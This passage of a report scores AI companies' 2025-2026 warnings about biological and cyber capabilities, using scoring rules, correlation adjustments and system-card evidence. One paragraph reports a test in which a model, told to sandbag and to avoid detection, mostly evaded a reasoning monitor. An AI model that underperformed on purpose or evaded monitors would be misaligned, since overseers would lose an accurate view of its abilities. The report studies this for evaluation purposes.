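Medical researchers face the same situation when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They call such cases censored, meaning that the event hasn't happened by the cut-off date and nobody knows what happens later. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, set out how to score these cases properly. The scorer combines the forecast's probabilities for all outcomes after the cut-off into a single probability of "nothing by the cut-off", and then applies an ordinary proper score. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for an open case is minus the logarithm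 of that probability.

A warning that gives a 60% chance of a crossing within 12 months, at a constant hazard rate, implies a 63% chance of no crossing in the first six. If those six months pass without a crossing, the log penalty so far is 0.46. If the remaining six do too, it rises to 0.92. A scorer who called the warning a failure after six months would apply the full 0.92 too early. Scorers can therefore give a pending warning a fair provisional score, provided that the issuer has said how the probability is spread over the window.

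Such a score doesn't cover what an issuer said about the time after the cut-off. If the cut-off is month 18, two issuers who agree up to then but disagree about month 20 get the same score. The method also assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to how close the crossing is. A fixed calendar date meets that condition, but if a company stopped publishing test results once they began to look alarming, the cut-off would depend on the results, and the published record would understate how close the crossing was.

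Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, adapt the Brier score to studies in which the observation cut-off is known for every case. A public record of warnings with stated windows and a fixed audit date would meet that condition.

Combining quarters in the same way lets a scorer grade a forecast when nobody knows exactly when a model crossed the threshold. Suppose a test at month 9 showed that no model had the ability, and a test at month 15 showed that one did. The crossing came in the fourth or fifth quarter. With a 20% quarterly hazard, the forecast gave those two quarters a combined probability of 18%, which scores 1.69.

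### How much ten warnings are worth

Warnings can still be correlated when their time windows don't overlap. An issuer may use the same tests on successive models, which tend to resemble each other, and the same people may interpret the results. If a test makes every model look more dangerous than it is, every warning that relies on it will overstate the danger.

Suppose n warnings are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation r. Averaging independent warnings would divide the variance of the error by n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, which statisticians call the design effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish. The effective sample size is therefore

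n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten warnings with a correlation of r = 0.8 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent warnings (10 / 8.2). Adding more warnings can't raise this number above 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 warnings | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 warnings | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 warnings | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit on warnings | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

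Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called these upper bounds "remarkably low". *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

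Forecasts behave the same way. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that pooling many teams' forecasts of infectious disease improved them by 34%, when pooling independent and unbiased forecasts would have improved them by 97%. One cluster of 14 models had an average correlation of 0.86, so by the formula it was worth about 1.1 independent models.

Warnings from different companies should be less correlated than warnings from one company, but they still aren't independent. Two companies may rely on the same public benchmark or outside evaluator, and their staff may read each other's reports before issuing their own. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses cases where experts agree partly because they have seen the same evidence. Models from different companies also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model from Google and one from the company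 Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors. If companies use AI models to grade their safety tests, some of this correlation may carry over to their results.

Warnings from a second source can still add much more evidence than further warnings from the first. Suppose five warnings from one company correlate at 0.8, so together they count as 1.19 independent warnings. Five more from the same company would raise the total to only 1.22. Five from another company would raise it to 1.75 if the correlation between the two companies' warnings were 0.3.

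These correlations are only illustrations. Nobody can estimate the real figure for AI warnings without many resolved cases. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, because the formula concerns only shared *errors*, and companies may also agree because they are all correct. For now, the best guide is what the warnings have in common. For example, OpenAI's two August 2026 warnings about Astra rested on the same preliminary tests, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

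When warnings are correlated, counting them separately can exaggerate an issuer's failures as well as its successes. If twenty warnings each have a 5% chance of coming true, all twenty will fail 36% of the time if they are independent, but 95% of the time if they all come true or fail together. In the second case, a long run of failures is hardly any evidence against the issuer.

### Why the usual corrections need more events

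Economists have dealt with overlapping forecasts for decades. A standard way to compare two forecasters is the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between their scores by the standard error of that average. When windows overlap, neighbouring scores are positively correlated, and a formula that treats them as independent underestimates the standard error.

The usual corrections measure how strongly scores move together at each distance and add that to the variance. The scorer looks back up to six days for seven-day forecasts issued daily, and up to three warnings for 12-month warnings issued quarterly. *Forward Exchange Rates as Optimal Predictors of Future Spot Rates* (Hansen and Hodrick, 1980) introduced a correction of this kind, which gives every distance within the overlap full weight. It can produce a negative variance, which makes no sense. *A Simple, Positive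 Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix* (Newey and West, 1986) prevented that by giving less weight to pairs of scores that are further apart.

Both corrections make the standard error for the five warnings too small. The hit rate is 80%, with a standard error of 18 percentage points if the warnings are treated as independent. Neighbouring windows share nine of their 12 months, so the true uncertainty should be greater. But the Hansen–Hodrick correction reduces the standard error to 11 points, and Newey–West reduces it to 15. One failure followed by four hits is too short a record to show how the outcomes of neighbouring warnings are correlated, and the single failure makes the estimated correlation negative, which lowers the standard error.

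Alternatively, the scorer can resample in blocks, building thousands of imaginary records from runs of consecutive warnings in the real one. This preserves the overlap within each run. In the example, there are only two possible blocks of four warnings. One has three hits and the other has four, but every hit is the same crossing, so none of the imaginary records can represent a year without a crossing.

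The corrections work well in long records. Brehmer and colleagues say that the Diebold–Mariano test typically needs a number of test times "in the low thousands", which they had. *ForeComp* (2026) found that with 75 forecasts, one common version of the test reported a nonexistent difference 10% to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Newer versions that demand stronger evidence stayed close to 5%. Another study with overlapping windows, *The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026), had to raise the usual cut-off for a significant result from 1.96 to between 2.13 and 2.73.

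More frequent warnings would not solve this. *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2020) found more bias in estimates from overlapping data than in estimates from separate periods, even though the overlapping data had more observations. A record with only one or two crossings contains little information about how well an issuer predicts them, and adjusting the margin of error cannot add any.

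### Checking the record after every launch

People will want to check an issuer's record whenever a new model comes out, and may announce a verdict as soon as the record looks decisive. Ordinary tests aren't valid when used this way, because the number of cases has to be fixed in advance. Each extra check adds another chance of mistaking luck for skill. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) reports simulations in which a test with a nominal 5% error rate had an actual error rate of 12% when the user checked the record at three points along the way and stopped at the first significant result. With more checks, the error rate reached 15%.

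Their alternative works like a bet against the claim that a baseline forecast is at least as good as the issuer's. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the issuer every quarter, at odds set by the baseline. If the claim is true, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Anyone can check the stake at any time without weakening that guarantee. Henzi and Ziegel call the stake an e-value.

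The earlier issuer gave 10% for four quarters and 50% for the fifth. Against a constant baseline of 20%, each quiet quarter multiplies the stake by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the crossing multiplies it by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. After five quarters the stake is about 4, well short of 20. Although the issuer did very well, it would take three crossings predicted this well to reach 20.

When windows overlap, Henzi and Ziegel split the record into interleaved series whose windows don't overlap, run a separate bet on each series, and average the results. The five warnings make four series: the warnings from months 0 and 12 form one, and the other three warnings each form their own. Suppose the issuer said 60% every time and the baseline said 40%. The first series has a failure and a hit, which leave its stake at 1. Each of the others has a hit and ends at 1.5, so the average is just under 1.4. Multiplying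 all five results together, as if they were independent, would have given 3.4. The valid method needs more data to reach a verdict because it makes so few assumptions. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses similar bets to check one issuer's calibration without comparing it with a rival.

Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that the baseline is at least as good *every* time. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the issuer was better on some occasion. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, compare average performance, which is closer to what people want to know about a company. They draw a band around the average difference in scores that has a 95% probability of covering the true value at all times simultaneously. The main version of their method requires scores with a fixed maximum, so it suits the Brier score better than the logarithmic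 score.

Choe and Ramdas tested the method on forecasts of 25,165 baseball games by the website FiveThirtyEight and by Las Vegas bookmakers. The bookmakers were better on average, but this became clear only after roughly 10,000 games. Short records can be badly misleading. In the seven games of the 2019 World Series, which the paper also covers, an imaginary fan who gave Washington at least a 60% chance in every game had an average Brier score of 0.27 (lower is better), while FiveThirtyEight and the bookmakers each scored about 0.30. A constant forecast of 50% scored 0.25, better than all three.

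### Forecasts that any issuer should beat

A score means little without something to compare it with. Four simple forecasts would make a reasonable minimum for AI warnings:

- Always warn, by giving a high probability in every quarter.
- Never warn, by giving a very low one.
- Give the same moderate hazard every quarter, perhaps from how often models crossed comparable thresholds in the past.
- Extend the trend of a public benchmark to the score that corresponds to the threshold, and raise the hazard as that date approaches.

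The table applies them to the five-quarter example, with invented numbers for each forecast. "Always" means 90% and "never" means 1% here, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 100% or 0% that turns out wrong.

| Forecast | Hazard in each quarter | Total logarithmic score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warn | 90% | 9.32 | 0.65 |
| Never warn | 1% | 4.65 | 0.20 |
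| Constant hazard | 20% | 2.50 | 0.16 |
| Benchmark trend | 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| The issuer | 10% four times, then 50% | 1.11 | 0.06 |

The issuer easily beats a constant hazard but barely beats the trend. A company with private test results and early access to its own models should be able to do better than a line anyone can draw through published scores. If it can't, the public may learn nothing new from its warnings, even if they are accurate.

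The trend is also the hardest baseline to set up fairly, because somebody has to choose the benchmark and the score that stands for the threshold, and models may reach the top of the benchmark before they reach the threshold. Whoever draws the trend line should publish it before the outcome is known, since it is easy to find a benchmark afterwards that pointed to the right month. The constant hazard should also be published in advance. The 20% in the table is the best possible constant, which nobody could have known at month 0.

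If there had been no crossing in the fifth quarter either, "never warn" would have had by far the best total, at 0.05. The issuer's total would still have been 1.11, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not a crossing happens, and the constant hazard's would have been almost the same, at 1.12. When crossings are rare, never warning will usually score best over a short period, but a single crossing can erase that lead. The crossing in the fifth quarter took "never warn" from 0.85 ahead of the constant hazard to 2.15 behind it.

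## The record of biological-weapons warnings, 2025 to 2026

Between February and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each warned that a model might soon give people dangerous help with biological weapons. None gave a numerical probability. OpenAI and Anthropic then applied safeguards as a precaution, without finding that any model had crossed the threshold, so the record's score depends on how the scorer treats those precautions.

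### Three warnings from OpenAI

The earliest warning is in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February 2025 with a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI rated the tool a Medium biological risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. But several tests indicated that OpenAI's models were also "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would cross the High threshold. OpenAI expected models to do so "in the near future".

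In April, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and found both below the High threshold. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* repeats the February warning word for word, introducing it with "As we wrote in our deep research system card". (The web version is dated March 2024, which must be a mistake, since it cites the February 2025 card.) The repetition confirmed that OpenAI hadn't changed its mind, but it can hardly be counted as a second forecast.

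OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, gives a firmer forecast. The company now expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High, although o3 remained below it. Dataconomy reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had told Axios he expected this of "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model". That limits the forecast to o3's successors, but because he said only "some", it is unclear how many could fall short before the forecast failed.

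In the June post, OpenAI also conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would use a model's help to make a weapon. A forecast that a model will reach High is therefore partly a prediction of how OpenAI will judge it.

Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a browser and run code, and treated it as High. That was 142 days after the February warning.

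OpenAI had rewritten its framework in the meantime. Under the February rules, it could release a model only if the remaining risk after safeguards was Medium or lower. Under the new rules, "High" describes what the model can do, and OpenAI can release a High model once it has sufficient safeguards. The rewrite doesn't change how a scorer should code the warning, because the February card had already described crossing the High threshold as meaningful help for novices with known threats, and OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent by much the same standard. But it may have made the High label easier to use, because a company loses less by applying a label that doesn't block a release.

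### The July precaution

In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results explain why. On the tests with published expert baselines, ChatGPT agent looked much like o3, which OpenAI had placed below High three months earlier:

- On a virology troubleshooting test it scored no higher than earlier models, and even the older GPT-4o was above the human average of 40%.
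- On ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can fix laboratory protocols, it had the best score of any OpenAI model but was still below the median expert's 42%.
- On a test of tacit knowledge it stayed under 80%, the score that experts reached by consensus.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small gains could carry a model across it without any single gain looking decisive. This is a good reason to apply safeguards early, since a company that waits for an obvious jump may never see one. But it also makes 17 July a poor estimate of when a model crossed the threshold. The 142 days are the time until OpenAI made its decision, and the ability could have arrived before that date, after it or not at all.

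The outside evidence was also mixed. Eight people from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, worked with a version of ChatGPT agent that seldom refused. They found it roughly as good as o3, except that it was better at tasks that require finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten questions from a test called World-Class Biology, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so o3 was bound to do badly on them. On 15 virology questions picked in a similar way, ChatGPT agent did no better than o3.

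OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, and these experts were estimating how much a novice would gain, which the uplift trials in a later section measure directly.

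OpenAI took the same approach with its next major release. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 7 August, treated the model's reasoning version as High, again without "definitive evidence", but also described it as "near the High threshold". The two statements are compatible only if treating a model as High doesn't mean that it is High. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the High label to all three models in a new family, including the two cheaper ones.

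### From "treating as High" to "meets"

More than a year after the ChatGPT agent decision, OpenAI still had not settled the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports four tests for the High level, each with an indicative threshold taken from expert performance.

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
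| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra was above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. Two of those three, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may now be too easy to be informative, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. Astra was above the threshold on only one of the other two tests.

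The tacit-knowledge result also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Because a model may refuse a question it could have answered, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and refused or sidestepped the equivalent of 16 more. It would have needed to get ten of those 16 right to reach 80%, which is plausible but not certain. Under this method, training a model to refuse more often can make it look more dangerous. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to this training, not to new ability.

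ProtocolQA scores suggest slow progress on at least one relevant skill. OpenAI first reported 43% for a version of o3 with web access and few refusals, then lowered that figure after removing more contaminated results. Seventeen months later, Astra scored between 41% and 45%. The testing conditions differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but there is no sign of a large gain.

SecureBio's results for Astra, which OpenAI includes in the card, are mixed. Astra set a record of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on World-Class Biology (61.6% against 67.6%). SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores instead of counting them as correct, so its results don't have the same side effect.

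OpenAI's wording in the card is inconsistent. In the summary of its assessments, OpenAI says it "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology and chemistry. In the biology section, it says it is treating Astra as High as a precaution, and that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Under the codes used here, Astra would be a confirmed crossing based on the summary and a precaution based on the biology section. The biology section is the better guide because it gives the reasoning.

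OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published ten weeks later on 17 November, no longer included the caveat in its headline finding. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both new models "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. He also reports that results on the High-level tests had fallen slightly since September. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in the stronger of the two models.

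OpenAI therefore made a stronger claim about models that did slightly worse on the relevant tests. It may have become more confident as evidence accumulated, or it may have dropped a qualification that no longer affected any decision because the safeguards were already in place. Either way, the change in wording is weak evidence that the models' abilities changed between September and November.

### The Critical level

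OpenAI had been using three interim tests for Critical, its higher biological threshold. For Astra it kept one, added three based on unpublished laboratory data, and reported results from the two retired tests for the last time. Astra crossed none of the cut-offs. Where OpenAI tested two versions of the model, the table gives the better score.

| Test | Astra's best score | Provisional cut-off |
|---|---|---|
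| AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage–plasmid Co-evolution (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra is closest to the cut-off on the AAV test. A simple baseline model scores 0.288 there, and Astra has covered about three quarters of the distance from that score to the cut-off. But GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 two months earlier, so there was no progress between the two models. On SHP2 the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, and two more gains of that size would reach the cut-off. However, two scores are too few to establish a trend, especially as a second version of Astra scored only 0.35.

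The cut-offs are also uncertain. OpenAI set the three new ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says setting them is difficult, and it expects to change both its methods and the cut-offs as it learns more. Any later announcement that a model has passed a cut-off should therefore include the model's score against the September 2026 figures.

Astra scored below the cut-offs on both retired tests, so replacing them just before a major release did not spare OpenAI a bad result. Its scores were 0.0% against a cut-off of 30% and 11.3% against a cut-off of 90%, both lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI says it had begun replacing the tests before it tested Astra. One test let some early versions of the model infer part of the answer from a variable's name. The other graded answers against a computer model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that Astra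 had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

A more serious doubt about these low scores is that the model could have hidden its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it sandbagged on the biology tests, but they do make a low score weaker evidence of inability than it was for earlier models.

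OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a life-sciences model released at the end of October, includes the same four Critical tests, so OpenAI has at least begun to produce results that can be compared across models. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 made small net progress on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical label but is "not so confident that they don't".

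None of this is a forecast, so there is nothing to score yet. Readers judging a future Critical warning could use these results as the starting point for the benchmark-trend baseline described in the previous section.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published its "substantial probability" warning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, a day before OpenAI's first warning. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with precautionary safeguards 87 days after its own warning.

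Even the phrase "our next model" was ambiguous, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, with Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard. A scorer would naturally choose Opus 4, because it was the more capable of the two and Anthropic had said it would put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model. But a company that issues a warning about its next model and then releases several at once has several chances to be right, unless it says in advance which one it means.

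Third-party notes list CB-1, the threshold for known weapons in the set Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, as "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview. This is the closest thing in Anthropic's record to a confirmed crossing, but it doesn't show whether the 2025 warning was correct, because that warning was about the next model, Opus 4. If Mythos Preview does have the ability, it could have first appeared in Opus 4, in Mythos Preview itself or in a model in between.

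CB-2, which covers novel weapons, is harder to score because its wording changed in May 2026. A model that gives a well-staffed team major help with a novel weapon, but cannot replace a world-leading specialist at every stage, would meet the earlier description but not the later one. A warning made in March about such a model would be confirmed under the wording at the time but rejected under the current wording, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model.

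Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement for Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear". A scorer can't count that as a confirmed crossing or a rejection, so any CB-2 warning that covered the model should stay pending until someone publishes a firmer finding.

### Google's alert

Google reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for its Critical Capability Level (CCL) on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, its next flagship model, had not reached the CCL.

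That makes the alert a rejected warning, but not necessarily a bad one, because a safety buffer that works well will often produce an alert without a crossing in the next round. Google's warning is easier to score than the others because it had a defined end and Google reported on the alert and the CCL separately. If Google had said only that it was applying extra safeguards to both models, the warning would have been another precaution with no clear outcome.

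### The ledger

Here are the five warnings together. For OpenAI and Anthropic, lead time runs to the day the company applied the safeguards.

| Issuer and date | Wording | Implied window | Outcome code | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 24 February 2025 | "substantial probability" that the next model "may require ASL-3 safeguards" | Next model | Treated as crossed as a precaution | 87 days |
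| OpenAI, 25 February 2025 | "on the cusp"; crossing "in the near future" | No end date | Treated as crossed as a precaution | 142 days |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The same words | No end date | Treated as crossed as a precaution | About three months |
| OpenAI, 18 June 2025 | "upcoming AI models" expected to reach High | Unspecified number of models | Treated as crossed as a precaution | 29 days |
| Google, August 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Until the next assessment | Rejected | None |

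Four of the five warnings ended in a precaution, so the overall score depends almost entirely on how the scorer treats precautions. The right-hand column below counts OpenAI's three warnings as one because they predicted the same threshold crossing.

| A precaution counts as | Warnings that came true | Predicted crossings that came true |
|---|---|---|
| A hit | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| A miss | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
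| Unresolved | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The false alarm ratio is 20% in the first row and 100% in the other two, so people who want to praise the companies or dismiss them can quote an accurate figure from this table. The bottom row is the most defensible reading of the events of 2025, but one resolved case is not enough to judge whether the companies forecast well.

A scoring rule doesn't help much, since none of the warnings included a probability. If a reader takes OpenAI's "near future" to mean an 80% chance of a crossing within a year, that implies a constant hazard of about 33% a quarter. July 2025 falls in the second quarter after the February warning, and the probability of a crossing in that quarter would be 22%. Under the previous section's illustrative baseline, a constant hazard of 20% a quarter, it would be 16%.

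A stake of 1 bet on OpenAI against that baseline would have grown to about 1.4 if the July precaution counts as a crossing, or shrunk to about 0.5 if no model crossed during the year. Both results are far below the 20 that would be strong evidence.

In November 2026, OpenAI stated that its models "meet" the High threshold. If a scorer accepts this, the crossing happened after OpenAI found o3 below High and before it released GPT-6.2. The June 2025 post restated that o3 was below the threshold, which leaves a 17-month interval between that post and the release. Whether the February warning came true then depends on the meaning of "near future". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 630 days after that warning, so a reader who took the phrase to mean a year would count the warning as correct only if the crossing came early in the interval.

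The method for crossings with unknown dates doesn't require choosing a day. If both forecasts continue at the same hazard after the first year, the 80% forecast gives the interval a probability of 54.5%, and the 20%-a-quarter baseline gives it 54.4%. The 80% forecast implied a much earlier crossing than the baseline, but they score almost the same because nobody knows whether the crossing came early or late in the interval, and better scoring can't supply that information.

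OpenAI's three warnings also add little to one another. The April warning was a copy, and all three came from the same company within four months. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the three would count as about 1.2 independent warnings. The later classifications of GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and Astra shouldn't count as further hits either. Once a company treats one model as High, it will usually treat a stronger successor the same way, whether or not the original decision was right.

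### When the issuer decides the outcome

In most of this record, the same company made the forecast, chose the tests, set the cut-offs and announced the result. OpenAI's classifications depended on its judgement throughout, and nobody could have worked them out from the scores alone. It placed o3 below High in April 2025 but treated ChatGPT agent as High in July, although the two models had similar scores on the main tests. In September 2026, Astra passed three of four indicative thresholds, and OpenAI still called the classification precautionary.

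A company making that judgement has incentives in both directions. If it has publicly predicted a High model within months, it may find it awkward to announce that the next one falls short, and taking a precaution can make it look far-sighted and responsible. But safeguards cost money, block some legitimate requests and may send customers elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to find that a model is still below the threshold. An outsider can't tell which incentive was stronger in a given case, so it would be a mistake to assume that self-resolved warnings always make the issuer look better than it is.

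These judgements are also likely to share the same errors. If OpenAI overestimates how much a high troubleshooting score would help a novice, it made that mistake in the February warning, in the July decision and in every classification since. The forecast would then match the outcome even though both were wrong. Ordinary scoring can't detect this because it assumes the outcome is correct. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because a rain gauge measures rainfall independently of their beliefs.

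Changes to the tests make the record harder to check over time. In 2025 OpenAI's virology test had 350 questions with a single correct option each, and a human average of 40%. The 2026 version has 322 questions, requires the model to pick every correct statement, and has an indicative threshold of 31%. OpenAI described 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' "consensus" baseline in 2025 and as the 80th percentile of experts in 2026. These may be sensible improvements and a correction of wording, but someone comparing the two cards could easily mistake a change in a test or its description for a change in a model.

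Outside testing only partly solves the problem. SecureBio can show that one model beats another on a fixed set of questions. It found no "distinct step change" in GPT-6.2, so OpenAI's firmer wording that month had no matching jump in independent results. But SecureBio's results don't show where on its scale a novice would begin to get meaningful help. OpenAI named laboratory uplift studies as the evidence that could overturn its High classification. Until such a study settles the question for a particular model, the 2025 warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic should keep both of their possible scores.

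## The record of warnings about hacking and automated AI research, 2025 to 2026

Warnings about hacking are easier to check than warnings about biology, because a tester can run an attack on a computer and see whether it works. OpenAI warned in November 2025 that models would soon cross its High threshold for cybersecurity, and less than ten months later it found that one model met the higher Critical threshold. Warnings about automated AI research are much harder to judge, because that ability grows gradually and nobody can say exactly when it crossed a threshold.

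### Three warnings about High

OpenAI released its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) with a new coding model on 18 November. The card rated the model below High in cybersecurity but predicted that models would cross that threshold "in the near future", a phrase OpenAI had used about biology nine months earlier. On 18 December, the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) also rated OpenAI's next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High and repeated the November prediction word for word.

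OpenAI's blog post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) came between those two. OpenAI reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company was therefore "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels".

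That sentence describes how OpenAI was preparing and makes no forecast, but Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported it as a warning that upcoming models were "likely" to pose a high risk. The word "likely" is not in OpenAI's post. If the post had been a forecast about each new model, it would have been wrong by the next day, when OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 was below High.

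The post also described High more broadly than the two system cards did. The cards describe a High model as one that removes the bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Under the post's description, a model that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions also qualifies. Assisting a skilled team is much easier than replacing it, so a model could have met the post's description but not the cards'.

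### The February precaution

On 5 February 2026, 79 days after the first warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) repeats the phrase from the biology decisions, stating that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. The model had passed OpenAI's "canary thresholds" on three tests. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High, so it could no longer rule High out.

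| Test | What OpenAI uses it to measure | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete operations on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test OpenAI associates with consistency. OpenAI ran its 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. The gain on Cyber Range looks more reliable. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passes nine of the same 15 scenarios, so anyone following this test would have seen scores fall slightly in December and then jump.

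Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better at hacking than GPT-5. The newer model solved 26 of 41 challenges, compared with 29 for GPT-5, over the same months in which OpenAI reported the rise from 27% to 76%. A feature that lets the model keep working after its memory fills up may explain part of the difference. OpenAI used the feature fully in its tests, while Irregular had little time to experiment with it.

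In February, Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not classified as High, scored 100% on the same test and matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in the other two categories. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in a separate test of long, multi-stage operations. On this evidence, February is no better an estimate of when models crossed the High threshold for hacking than July 2025 was for biology.

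OpenAI's public statements were firmer than its system card from the first day. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with the High safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By August, OpenAI was writing that it had "assessed" its previous models at the High threshold, without mentioning precaution.

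### The finding on Astra

OpenAI issued its next warning on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

To be Critical, a model must either find and exploit on its own unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, it described the first condition more loosely, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording omits the severity levels and the word "critical", and it leaves open the possibility that a person guides some of the steps.

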